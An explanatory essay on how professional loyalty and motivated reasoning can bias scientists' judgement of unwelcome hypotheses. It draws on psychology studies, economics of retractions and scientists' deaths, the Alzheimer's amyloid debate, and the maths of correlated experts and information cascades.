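# Professional loyalty and motivated reasoning among scientists: how they distort expert judgement and how to detect it

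## What it means for loyalty to bias a scientist's judgement

People reason in a motivated way when wanting a particular conclusion affects how they weigh the evidence. Psychologists have mostly studied this motivated reasoning in ordinary citizens thinking about politics or health. Scientists are susceptible too, and their motive can be loyalty to a discipline, to colleagues, or to a method their career depends on.

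This bias becomes a practical problem for everyone else when a hypothesis is unwelcome, meaning that it would harm the field most competent to judge it if it were true. For example, virologists are the obvious people to ask whether an epidemic began with an accident in a virology laboratory, but their laboratories would face closer regulation if it did. If most virologists dismiss the suggestion, a reader without their training has to decide how much weight to give their dismissal.

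A reader who accepts the experts' judgement outright ignores their stake in the answer, but one who rejects it outright ignores that they know far more than the reader does and that a hypothesis they find unwelcome can also be false. Deciding how far to trust them requires an account of what bias is, precise enough that a charge of bias could turn out to be wrong.

### Wanting to be accurate and wanting a particular answer

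Most later work builds on the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda defined motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She distinguished accuracy goals, the wish to reach the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular answer. A scientist who cares about her field will usually have both at once.

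Kunda argues that people who want to reach a conclusion ask themselves whether it is true, then search their memories for facts and rules of inference that would support it. They try to build a case that would satisfy a dispassionate observer, and if they cannot, they give the conclusion up. They therefore believe what they want only "to the extent that reason permits". The error comes from the search, which retrieves only part of what they know and would have retrieved a different part if they had wanted a different conclusion. Because they do not notice this, their judgement feels impartial to them.

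In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Men showed no such difference, though they presumably held the same background beliefs about caffeine. In a later experiment by Kunda and B. R. Sherman, readers with a reason to dislike a caffeine study's result listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated the methods as less sound. They could still tell the strong parts of the study from the weak ones, but they gave the strong parts less credit.

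Expert commentary can be biased without containing anything false. An expert can correctly criticise a study's sample size or controls and still be biased, if they would have accepted the same flaws in a study whose result they preferred.

### Confirmation bias, fraud and money

Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, whether or not one wants that belief to be true. It is easy to confuse with motivated reasoning because people often believe what they want to believe. A virologist who has spent thirty years tracing outbreaks to animals may dismiss evidence of a laboratory accident out of habit, without any wish to protect the profession.

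Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, argued that experimenters can separate motivated reasoning from confirmation bias by changing people's stake in a conclusion while leaving their existing beliefs alone. In one experiment he describes, people with pro-market outlooks rated the evidence for global warming much more highly after reading about geoengineering, a technological fix for climate change that would make curbs on emissions unnecessary. People with anti-market outlooks found the same evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading that emission limits had to be tightened. If confirmation bias alone explained these ratings, what people had read about remedies should have made no difference.

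Someone who commits fraud by inventing data knows that the data are invented, whereas motivated reasoning produces justifications that often deceive the person who produces them, as the philosopher Joshua May stresses in *Bias in Science* (2021). A large grey area lies between the two. May cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 91% admitted to at least one of ten questionable research practices, such as reporting only the studies that "worked". On his account, a researcher who badly wants a publication finds reasons why a shortcut is acceptable, and then takes it.

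A financial conflict of interest, by contrast, is a circumstance rather than a way of reasoning. It gives a person a motive, which may or may not affect what they conclude, and many motives don't involve money. May treats the desire for credit and status as a central source of bias in both the natural and social sciences. He cites trials of heart disease treatments funded mainly by the US National Institutes of Health. Of the trials published before 2000, 57% reported that the treatment had an effect. After that date investigators had to register their plans in advance, and the figure fell to 8%. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, something other than registration could explain the drop, but company money is not an obvious explanation.

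Loyalty also doesn't have to be selfish. May gives the example of a partisan who defends everything a president does, including policies that hurt the partisan's own finances. Similarly, a scientist can defend a laboratory out of loyalty even if she has never visited it and owes it nothing.

### Bias as a misjudged likelihood ratio

The definition so far depends on what happens in someone's mind. Kahan restated it in terms of Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a person's belief.

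Start with the prior, which is the probability one gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence in question, and write it as odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Then ask how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. That number is the likelihood ratio. If a certain finding would turn up 40% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time when it is false, its likelihood ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence has no bearing on the question, and a ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis. The updated odds are then

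$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

and with several independent pieces of evidence one multiplies by each ratio in turn.

Kahan points out that Bayes' rule doesn't specify where the likelihood ratio comes from. A reader who wants to be accurate bases it on how well the evidence distinguishes the hypothesis from its rivals. A reader with confirmation bias bases it on the prior, and one engaged in motivated reasoning bases it on whether the conclusion is welcome. Kahan had political groups in mind, but the same formula applies to professions. Loyalty therefore biases a scientist's judgement when she would have given the same evidence a different likelihood ratio if the conclusion had been harmless to her field.

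Suppose three people consider an unwelcome hypothesis and see the same three independent pieces of evidence, each with a true likelihood ratio of 4.

| Reader | Prior odds | Ratio given to each piece | Posterior odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 to 9 (10%) | 4 | 64 to 9 | about 88% |
| Grudging | 1 to 9 (10%) | 1.5 | 3.4 to 9 | about 27% |
| Sceptical but fair | 1 to 99 (1%) | 4 | 64 to 99 | about 39% |

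The grudging reader accepts that each piece of evidence counts for something, but gives it less weight than it deserves. Each reduction would be hard to object to on its own, but together they leave him and the fair reader on opposite sides of the question. He would need eleven such pieces of evidence to move him as far as three should have.

A low final estimate does not by itself show bias. The sceptical reader weighed all the evidence correctly and still gives the hypothesis only a 39% chance of being true. The grudging reader gives it 27%. A journalist who polled them both could not tell from those numbers which of them had reasoned badly, because the numbers don't show that her odds rose by a factor of 64 and his by a factor of about 3.4. Before accusing an expert of bias, one would also need to know where the expert started and how much weight each piece of evidence received.

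Even an expert who changes their belief only slightly can be unbiased. We can multiply the ratios only if the findings are independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, one finding doesn't change the probability of the next. If all three findings come from the same disputed dataset, the combined ratio may be well below 64, and an expert is right to give the second and third less weight.

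Experts may also have taken the evidence into account already. In a hypothetical example of Kahan's, two people read a study that favours a hypothesis and do not change their minds, because they had seen the study before and their priors already reflected it. The correct likelihood ratio for them on second reading is 1. Specialists must often be in this position, since they may have read a finding months before a newspaper presents it as new.

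### Why the charge is hard to prove

In real disputes, the reader doesn't know the true likelihood ratio. Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that without it, even someone who knows an expert's prior and final belief cannot tell whether the expert updated fairly.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, reviewed research on why Americans disagree about climate change. Much of that research blames motivated reasoning, but they concluded that most of the data could be explained equally well by people trying to be accurate but trusting different sources. A person who rejects a scientific report because they distrust scientists ends up with the same belief as someone who rejects it because the conclusion is unpleasant. Druckman and McGrath call this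 the observational equivalence problem. It also applies to experts. A virologist who gives little weight to an anonymous intelligence leak may be protecting the field, or may have learned that such leaks tend to be wrong.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the psychology, lists what triggers motivated reasoning among the open questions. Kunda thought any wish was enough. Later authors have argued that it takes a threat to a person's self-concept, and that the bias grows with the importance of the threatened belief to the person's identity. If the later authors are right, a scientist's professional identity would be a likely trigger.

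Researchers are also uncertain about the mental process involved. People remember agreeable information slightly better than disagreeable information, but the effect is small and varies from study to study. People also prefer to read what agrees with them, and studies have found this tendency among clinical psychologists making diagnoses. But reading habits are ambiguous evidence, because someone who seeks out the other side's papers may be open-minded or may be looking for flaws. The clearest signs of bias come from how people rate the quality of evidence they are shown.

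Ratings of a study's strength have no benchmark. If a participant gives a study four out of seven, we don't know what the unbiased score would have been. Researchers also disagree about what an unbiased person would do. Some hold that it is rational to look harder at a study that contradicts one's well-founded beliefs, since such a study is more likely to contain a mistake. Others reply that this approach is only as good as the beliefs themselves, and that a study's findings have no bearing on whether its method is sound. Hutmacher and colleagues think no experiment can settle which standard is right. The sceptical reader in the table shows why the disagreement matters. Her prior of 1 to 99 might rest on a long record of similar cases, or on years of taking her colleagues' word for things. In the second case, loyalty had already influenced her judgement before she saw the evidence.

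Hutmacher and colleagues still consider the basic effect robust, with replications across many topics and designs. Some experiments also avoid the benchmark problem. In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) ran four studies with 4,010 participants, some of whom judged the quality of a piece of politically charged research before learning what it had found. These participants' ratings served as the impartial standard. Participants who knew the result departed from that standard, and their preferences and prior beliefs each contributed independently. This is good evidence that wanting a conclusion to be true distorts judgement beyond the effect of already believing it, at least among partisans judging political research.

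It is less clear whether training protects scientists. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* (2016), Kahan reviewed findings that members of the public who are better at quantitative reasoning are more polarised on contested facts, apparently because they are better at arguing themselves into beliefs. Professionals may be different. Kahan and his colleagues gave politically loaded problems of statutory interpretation to judges, lawyers, law students and the public. The judges and lawyers converged on the same answers regardless of their values, while the law students and the public split according to theirs. But the judges and lawyers agreed in this way only on legal questions, and were as divided as everyone else on climate change or marijuana.

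This could mean that experts are trustworthy within their own field. Kahan also raises the less reassuring possibility that experts converge on claims so bound up with the field's identity that accepting them has become a mark of basic competence. Experiments on scientists are scarce, but in at least one, researchers judged a study's methods by its result. An unwelcome hypothesis is hard to fit to either of Kahan's readings, because it both falls within the experts' competence and threatens their professional identity.

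### A distorted belief or a distorted statement

An expert may also weigh the evidence fairly and think a hypothesis quite likely, but publicly dismiss it because of how colleagues would react. Social scientists call this preference falsification, or self-censorship if she keeps quiet instead. Groupthink and conformity, the pressures that lead members of a group to suppress doubts or fall in with their peers, can distort either what an expert believes or what she says.

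An expert's statement is evidence for the reader. Its likelihood ratio depends on how much more likely she is to dismiss the hypothesis if it is false than if it is true. Loyalty can distort her belief or only her statement, and both distortions push that ratio towards 1, but they call for different checks. If her belief is distorted, she will sincerely say the same thing in private as in public, so promising confidentiality doesn't help, and the distortion shows only in how she handles evidence. If only her statement is distorted, her private remarks will differ from her public ones, and her real judgement is worth having if anyone can obtain it.

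Survey researchers have faced the same question in politics. Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that Democrats and Republicans gave less divergent answers to factual questions when correct answers earned money, and inferred that part of the usual gap comes from people expressing support for their side rather than reporting what they believe. Kahan objects that ordinary citizens earn nothing for being right about such facts, so the paid answers are the artificial ones. His objection seems weaker for scientists, whose work rewards being right, though slowly. For them, a gap between paid and unpaid answers could plausibly reveal a judgement they had been holding back.

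Each failure can also make the other worse. Little and Nunnari assigned online participants to argue for or against real ballot propositions. Among participants who learned their side only after reading about the proposition, those who argued for it were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against it. Among those who knew their side before reading, the gap was nearly 12%. In a companion study, it made no such difference whether participants learned which party backed a proposition before or after reading. This suggests that having to make a case biases how people read evidence more than party loyalty does. The participants were volunteers with little at stake, so the results may not apply to working scientists. Still, a scientist who agrees to speak for her field before much of the evidence on a controversy is in resembles the participants who knew their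 side before reading.

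## What the experts stand to lose

A reader usually cannot see how an expert weighed the evidence, but can often find out what stake she had in the answer. An expert's stake in a hypothesis is what she would gain or lose if people came to accept it, so identifying it means comparing what would happen to her if they did with what would happen if they did not. For example, a virologist who relies on government grants has a stake in the origin of an epidemic if her funder would cancel her programme on learning that a laboratory like hers had started it. Relying on the grants does not by itself give her a stake, because they might continue wherever the epidemic began.

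Most of what scientists can lose falls under five headings, and public records reveal something about each.

| Stake | What to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Would funders cut this line of work if the hypothesis were true? | Funding acknowledgements, public grant databases |
| Data and collaborators | Who supplies the expert's samples, data or co-authors, and would the hypothesis embarrass them? | Author lists, data-access statements |
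| Reputation | Which of the expert's published claims would turn out to be wrong? | Her earlier papers and interviews |
| Friendships | Would the blame fall on people she knows? | Joint papers, shared supervisors |
| Regulation | Would officials restrict a method she uses? | Her past responses to proposed rules |

Government action can be the largest of these stakes, because it affects even people who had no part in what provoked it. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang fraudulently claimed to have isolated stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) recount in *Retractions* that the South Korean government then curtailed investment in stem cell research for five years. Stem cell researchers across the country therefore had a stake in whether Hwang's result was sound, even if they had never met him.

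Scientists' friendships are hard to measure because nobody records them systematically, and the value of access to data is nearly as hard. Grants and collaborations are better documented, and economists have used those records to study what happens when a field suddenly loses its most powerful member.

### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. It started with 12,935 elite researchers in the United States, about 5% of the field's academic workforce, who stood out for their grants, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

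The economists needed to define a field without relying on who worked with whom. They started with the papers from each star's last five years that listed the star as last author, the position that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each paper, a search algorithm in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, used keywords, titles and abstracts to find other papers on the same topic. Each cluster of papers counted as one subfield. The stars who died had 3,076 subfields, which averaged about 76 papers each by the year of the star's death.

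Activity in any subfield rises and falls, so comparing it before and after a star's death would not isolate the effect of the death. For each dead star's paper, Azoulay and colleagues found papers from the same journal and year by stars who were still alive, matching them on the star's age, the number of authors and the number of citations. This produced 31,142 comparison subfields, which had followed similar paths to the dead stars' subfields before the deaths. The estimated effect of a death is the change in the dead star's subfields minus the change in the comparison subfields over the same period. The count excludes the star's own papers, so losing them cannot by itself produce a decline.

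Afterwards, papers by the star's collaborators, meaning anyone who had ever published with the star, fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fell by about 23% for collaborators and rose by about 12% for others. Both effects grew with time, and after five years the non-collaborators' extra papers fully made up for the collaborators' missing ones.

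The fall among collaborators gives a rough idea of how much a scientist's work can depend on one powerful colleague. It doesn't measure what a scientist would lose by quarrelling with that colleague, since a death also takes away ideas, advice and a working laboratory. But a researcher deciding whether to contradict an eminent co-author in public has reason to consider that dependence.

The rise came mostly from outsiders, many of whom had never published in the subfield before, and the star's existing competitors contributed little. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent literature from elsewhere. The number of their papers that ended up among the most cited 1% of biomedical papers rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers did not increase.

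Few of the stars had the formal power to keep these people out. In the five years before their deaths, three of the 452 sat on the panels that review NIH grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a luminary was enough to deter outsiders. After a star's death, outsiders' papers rose by about 13% in subfields where the star had an above-average citation count, and by about 4% in the others.

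The evidence against the stars' allies is somewhat stronger. The economists split the subfields of the more eminent stars by how closely their researchers worked together and by how much influence the star's collaborators had.

| Before the star's death | Change in outsiders' papers where this was low | Where this was high |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborators on NIH review panels | +14% | −8% |
| Editorials written by collaborators | +16% | +9% |
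| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |
| Tendency of co-authors to work in closed circles | +14% | +7% |

Every row suggests gatekeeping, including the last, the measure closest to friendship, but none is conclusive. The 8% fall is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and several of the other contrasts are also too imprecise to rule out chance. Deaths occur more or less at random, but influential allies are not spread randomly across subfields, so subfields with many of them may differ in other ways that discourage newcomers. Azoulay and colleagues present these comparisons as correlations. They add that gatekeeping can help a young field by letting its members build on shared assumptions, and that the newcomers did not publish more overall, because they wrote less in the fields they came from.

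The study is also weaker evidence about belief than its title suggests. It measured where scientists published, and a scientist can avoid a crowded subfield without anyone having misjudged her ideas. The newcomers' papers did not generally overturn what the field had thought. Earlier researchers had tested Planck's remark more literally, by asking whether established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories, and found little support for it. The early deaths do show that outsiders respond to the presence of powerful insiders. When a field seems unanimous, some people who would have disagreed may have gone to work on something else.

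### What one retraction costs the neighbours

A scientist can also lose citations when someone else's paper on the same topic is retracted. Journals retract about one paper in ten thousand, usually because of fraud or error. In *Retractions*, Azoulay and colleagues took 1,104 retracted biomedical papers and used the PubMed algorithm to find about 60,000 others on the same topics, leaving out any that shared an author with the retracted paper. After the retraction, citations to the related papers fell by almost 6% relative to the articles printed next to them in the same journals, and the gap widened over the following years.

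How many citations the related papers lost depended on why the journal had withdrawn the paper. If the findings remained valid, as when a publisher had printed a paper twice by mistake, the related papers lost none. If the findings were doubtful or plainly wrong, they lost between 6% and 9%. The retracted papers themselves lost 69%, but a field contains many papers, so the smaller losses add up. The economists put the total at about 75 citations per affected field, equivalent to removing one paper from the 7% most cited.

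Funding and new research fell much further. After a retraction that left the findings unusable, the number of new papers on the topic dropped by about 27% relative to comparison fields, and the number of NIH grants by about two-thirds. Azoulay and colleagues credited a grant to a field only if it led to a paper there within three years, so part of the fall in grants may reflect the fall in papers.

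Some of this is science working as it should. If a celebrated result turns out to be false, the research area around it may hold fewer discoveries than scientists had hoped, and they are right to leave. The economists also looked for signs of stigma. Related papers lost citations after deliberate deception but not, on average, after honest mistakes, even when the retracted papers left equally little to build on. Academic authors cut their citations to the related papers by about 5%, whereas authors in private companies, who presumably care less about academic standing, hardly cut theirs at all. There could be an innocent explanation, because one discovered fraud may be a reason to suspect others in the same area. But the contrast between universities and companies is hard to explain if everyone was only updating their view of the science.

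Researchers who did nothing wrong therefore lose citations when someone else's misconduct comes to light. This gives them a shared interest in the misconduct staying hidden. That interest is strongest in the most active fields, where related papers lost about 14% of their citations. Surveys of self-censorship are more direct evidence than citation counts of whether anyone keeps quiet for this reason.

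Scientists who have a paper retracted have more to fear. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) followed 1,737 scientists from all disciplines who had a single retraction each. It compared their 45,039 earlier papers, none of which was at fault, with others that had been gathering citations at the same rate. When someone other than the authors had reported the problem, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year, and by 12.5% from the fifth year on. A typical author had about 26 earlier papers, which together lost nearly as many citations a year as the retracted paper did.

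A retraction harms eminent scientists more than others in some circumstances and barely harms them in others. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) compared 376 American faculty members who had a retraction with 759 who had not, and found a 10% fall in citations to their earlier work. Eminent scientists suffered more than others when the cause was misconduct, but not when it was an honest mistake. Within a team of co-authors, however, the less distinguished members suffer more. A 2019 analysis by Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi, summarised in the newsletter article *Does Science Self-Correct?*, found that citations to other work barely fell for the most eminent tenth of authors but fell significantly for their less distinguished co-authors. A junior member of a famous laboratory who finds an error in its work may have the most to lose from reporting it and be the least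 able to withstand the consequences.

### The price of admitting a mistake

When authors reported their own error, however, Lu and colleagues found no significant loss of citations to the authors' earlier papers. The retracted paper itself fared no better than other retracted papers. Authors initiated only about 22% of retractions, and the mistakes they reported may have been more innocent than the ones other people exposed. Confessing might therefore not have protected the scientists whose mistakes others exposed.

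In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that other researchers had repeated a study and failed to get its result. Scientists who imagined this happening to their own finding expected more damage to their reputation than they thought a colleague would suffer. They also judged that admitting the error after a failed replication would harm a scientist's reputation less than not admitting it.

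In *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) put similar questions to 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers. All three groups judged scientists more by how they pursued knowledge and responded to replications than by whether their original results were true. All three also preferred a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results, though the researchers believed that the exciting scientist would get more rewards.

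That last belief makes the evidence less reassuring. Even if her colleagues would not hold her in contempt, a scientist may be right to fear for her next job, because opinions on a questionnaire don't determine who gets posts or grants. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) also points to survey evidence that worries about failed replications may be well founded. Scientists have little reason to worry about citations, at least. According to *Self-correction in science* (2022), retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half, while a failed replication has a much weaker effect, if it has any.

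Few scientists publicly disown their own findings, whatever they would actually lose by doing so. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which collected 13 statements from psychologists explaining why they no longer trusted one of their own published findings. An accompanying survey suggested that many scientists have such doubts but rarely make them public. An expert's silence about her earlier work is therefore weak evidence that she still believes it.

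Some critics think scientists are penalised too little for being wrong. The statistician Andrew Gelman argued in *Reputational incentives and post-publication review* (2017) that if researchers are rewarded for publishing and not penalised for errors, they have every reason to be careless. He wants people to link errors to the researchers who made them, and mentions that he once published a false theorem and once retracted the empirical half of an argument because he and his colleagues had coded a variable backwards. His proposal is compatible with the findings of Lu and colleagues if the penalty is for refusing to correct a mistake. A penalty for the mistake itself would make scientists more careful, but also more defensive once they had made one.

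### Alzheimer's research and the charge of gatekeeping

Two proteins accumulate in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Amyloid-beta forms plaques between the neurons, and tau forms tangles inside them. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which took shape in the early 1990s, the build-up of amyloid sets off the disease. The hypothesis dominated the search for treatments for decades, during which many drugs failed. Its critics accuse its supporters of holding back research into alternatives.

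Jones (2022), who once worked in the field, describes the split in *Tribalism, Fraud, and the Loss of Perspective in Alzheimer's Disease Research*. Insiders joked about "βaptists" and "Tauists". Some tau researchers spoke publicly of an amyloid "cabal" or "mafia", and some complained that its dominance kept promising ideas about tau from getting funded. Jones blames a system in which scientists need to have been right to impress the committees that decide on grants and jobs, so they side with the powerful and attack their rivals' ideas. He says he does not know how much truth there is in the accusations.

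A laboratory that had spent twenty years on amyloid stood to lose grants, reputation and the value of its past work if tau turned out to matter more in Alzheimer's disease. But a list of rejected tau proposals would not show that reviewers were protecting those interests. Funders turn down many proposals of every kind, and honest reviewers who thought the case for amyloid was stronger would also have favoured it. They had grounds for thinking so, since inherited mutations in the gene for amyloid's parent protein cause Alzheimer's in middle age. The rejections would suggest bias if scientists with no career in amyloid had scored the same proposals much higher.

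Jones wrote after a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota was accused of falsifying images in a well-known amyloid paper from 2006. Some newspapers implied that decades of research depended on this one paper. Jones replies that the hypothesis was much older and that many other groups were already studying the same kinds of amyloid, so the field would have looked much the same without the paper. The journal retracted it in 2024, which damages the reputations of those involved more than it damages the hypothesis. Jones reports that the feud has become less intense and that researchers increasingly favour models in which both proteins play a part.

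Drug trials have since given both camps some support. US regulators fully approved lecanemab in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024. Both are antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain. In lecanemab's main trial, patients in the early stages of the disease declined about 27% less over eighteen months than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Some patients developed swelling or bleeding in the brain. Critics who called amyloid a complete dead end were therefore wrong, but the results have not vindicated supporters who expected its removal to halt the disease. Tau drugs have also disappointed, including an antibody that Johnson & Johnson abandoned in November 2025 after it failed to slow patients' decline.

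The antibody results are evidence about whether amyloid helps to cause the disease, but none of these trials can settle the charge of gatekeeping. Reviewers can shut out the rivals of a correct theory or fund a mistaken one after a fair contest, so finding out whether amyloid's supporters treated tau fairly would require the review panels' records.

### Critics have stakes too

Tau researchers compete for the same grants as amyloid researchers, so the people who complained of a cabal stood to gain from being believed. Critics often have such an interest. Outsiders who moved into a subfield after its star scientist died wrote some of the most cited papers there. In *Retractions*, Azoulay and colleagues found that papers which a retracted article had cited gained about 6% in citations after the retraction, presumably because researchers went back to the older work and built on that instead.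 A scientist who exposes a rival's error may both serve the public and promote her own research. People outside the profession who press an unwelcome hypothesis can have books, audiences or lawsuits that depend on it.

A stake is also a poor guide to which individuals have reasoned badly, because colleagues tend to share it. The librarian Lisa Janicke Hinchliffe responded to Jones's account of the pressures behind research fraud by commenting that thousands of researchers work under the same incentives without committing fraud. Jones answered that bad incentives can still make fraud more frequent. Similarly, a strong stake makes motivated reasoning more likely across a profession, but a virologist who weighed the evidence fairly and one who did not may have the same grants, friends and reputations to protect.

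## Whether the experts judged independently

Colleagues who share a stake also tend to share data, teachers and opinions, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts. The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a group is more likely than not to pick the right one of two answers, and chooses independently of the others, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For example, if each expert is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78% of the time, and in a group of eleven, 92%.

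Dietrich and Spiekermann warn in *Social Epistemology* that theorems implying that huge groups are infallible depend on unsuitable premises. More defensible premises still imply that groups do better than individuals. Independence is the premise most likely to fail among colleagues.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of fourteen AI advisers, each right 70% of the time, but the mathematics is the same for people. A common influence made the advisers tend to err together, and a correlation measured its strength, from 0 (no common influence) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). The paper gives the chance that all fourteen are wrong, and the same model gives the chance that all fourteen are right. If the advisers are equally accurate whichever answer is true, dividing the second chance by the first gives the likelihood ratio of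 a unanimous verdict.

| Correlation | All fourteen right | All fourteen wrong | Likelihood ratio of their agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1 in 20 million | about 140,000 |
| 0.2 | 6% | 1 in 2,000 | about 130 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1 in 66 | about 13 |

One such adviser's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 70 to 30, or about 2.3. When three independent advisers agree, the ratio is about 13, so a unanimous panel of fourteen with a correlation of 0.5 is no stronger evidence than a unanimous panel of three independent advisers. As the correlation rises, unanimity also becomes much more common, even though it is weaker evidence.

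### Why fifty experts may be worth two or three

When experts give numerical estimates, a short formula converts their number into an equivalent number of independent experts. Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely the errors spread, and any two experts' errors have the same correlation, *r*. The variance of the error in their average is then

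$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

If the experts were independent, *r* would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/n. To find how many independent experts would give an equally precise average, set the expression equal to σ²/n_eff and solve:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For 50 experts and a correlation of 0.4, this gives 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.4) = 50 / 20.6, or about 2.4. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.5 here, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows for panels of AI models. Economists and decision analysts have known about such limits for decades. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) called the limits they derived "remarkably low".

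The formula uses the correlation between the experts' errors, but a reader sees only their answers. Fifty astronomers who agree that the Earth orbits the Sun may never have made the same error. They agree because they are right, so agreement alone is not evidence that experts copied each other.

Real communities rarely have the same correlation between every pair of members. If the 50 experts work in five laboratories of ten, with a correlation of 0.9 between colleagues in the same laboratory and none between laboratories, the average correlation across all pairs is about 0.165, so the formula gives an effective number of 5.5. The number of laboratories is much closer to this than the number of experts.

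The formula also applies to averages and can mislead when used for votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives a case in which everyone follows one source on some questions and judges separately on the rest. If 51 experts, each right 70% of the time, follow the source on 40% of questions, the correlation between their votes is 0.4 and their effective number is again about 2.4. But their majority is almost always right on the other 60%, which makes it right about 88% of the time overall. A majority of three equally accurate, independent experts would be right about 78% of the time.

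Averaging experts' judgements does little to remove a bias they share. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) models committees whose members have lasting biases and random errors that change with each judgement. If the part of the bias that varies between people has a correlation of 0.9 within a committee, averaging twelve members' judgements reduces it only about as much as having 1.1 independent members would. The same averaging cuts random error to 0.29 of a single member's, so the committee is much more consistent than one person but almost as biased. Averaging does nothing to a bias that every possible member has. If all virologists lean against a hypothesis because the same regulations would affect them all, a poll of a thousand of them will lean the same way.

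Calculating *r* requires knowing the right answers, so nobody can do it for a live controversy, but researchers can do it for AI models on questions with an answer key. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on about 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The figure is weak evidence about virologists, who do not learn their trade the way language models do. The 0.4 in the example above is also only an illustration.

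Even highly correlated experts count as at least one expert, since the formula never gives a number below 1. Davis-Stober (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, worked out when a group's average will beat a randomly chosen member despite bias and dependence. A reader who finds that a consensus was not independent therefore has reason to treat it as the view of fewer experts, but not to prefer a lone dissenter.

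### Information cascades and panel discussions

Experts can make the same errors because they learned from the same textbooks or rely on the same instruments. They can also pick up errors from each other, as may have happened when physicists' measurements of a constant clustered around an earlier, mistaken value. This can happen without loyalty or fear, as in an information cascade, where people have good reason to follow earlier judgements instead of their own evidence. The economist Abhijit Banerjee and others described such cascades in 1992.

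Suppose scientists announce in turn whether they believe a hypothesis. Each starts with even odds and has one private clue that is right 70% of the time. The first two scientists have clues against the hypothesis, and both say they reject it. The third has a clue in favour, but she can infer that the first two had clues against. Two clues against and one in favour make the hypothesis improbable, so she says she rejects it too. Everyone after her is in the same position and does the same, whatever their clues suggest.

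If a hundred scientists speak, their unanimous verdict is based on only the first two clues. When the hypothesis is true, there is a 9% chance that both of those clues are misleading. The whole profession then rejects the hypothesis, even though about 70% of its members privately hold evidence for it. If they had all written down their clues before anyone spoke, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

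Discussion can also make experts agree without making them more accurate. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent the same submissions to two separate committees. Arbuzov recounts that each time, one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* reports earlier research in which reviewers discussed a submission after writing separate reviews. Members of the same panel came to agree more with each other, but two panels discussing the same submission agreed no more than before, and often less. If discussion had moved both panels towards the right answer, it should also have moved them towards each other.

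Some researchers think independence is overrated. *Collective Intelligence*, a paper on deliberating groups, argues that adding up individual opinions is a poor substitute for reasoned discussion except in limited circumstances. Experts who never talk cannot correct each other's mistakes. Independence can be combined with discussion if experts record their own judgements before they argue, which is how many conferences and grant committees already work. A reader can then see whether people changed their minds and ask which argument persuaded them.

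### Groupthink and the evidence for it

The best-known account of how discussion goes wrong is *Groupthink* (1971), by the psychologist Irving Janis. Janis asked why able people in the American government had made disastrous decisions together, such as the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He concluded that members of a close-knit group can become so keen to agree that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically.

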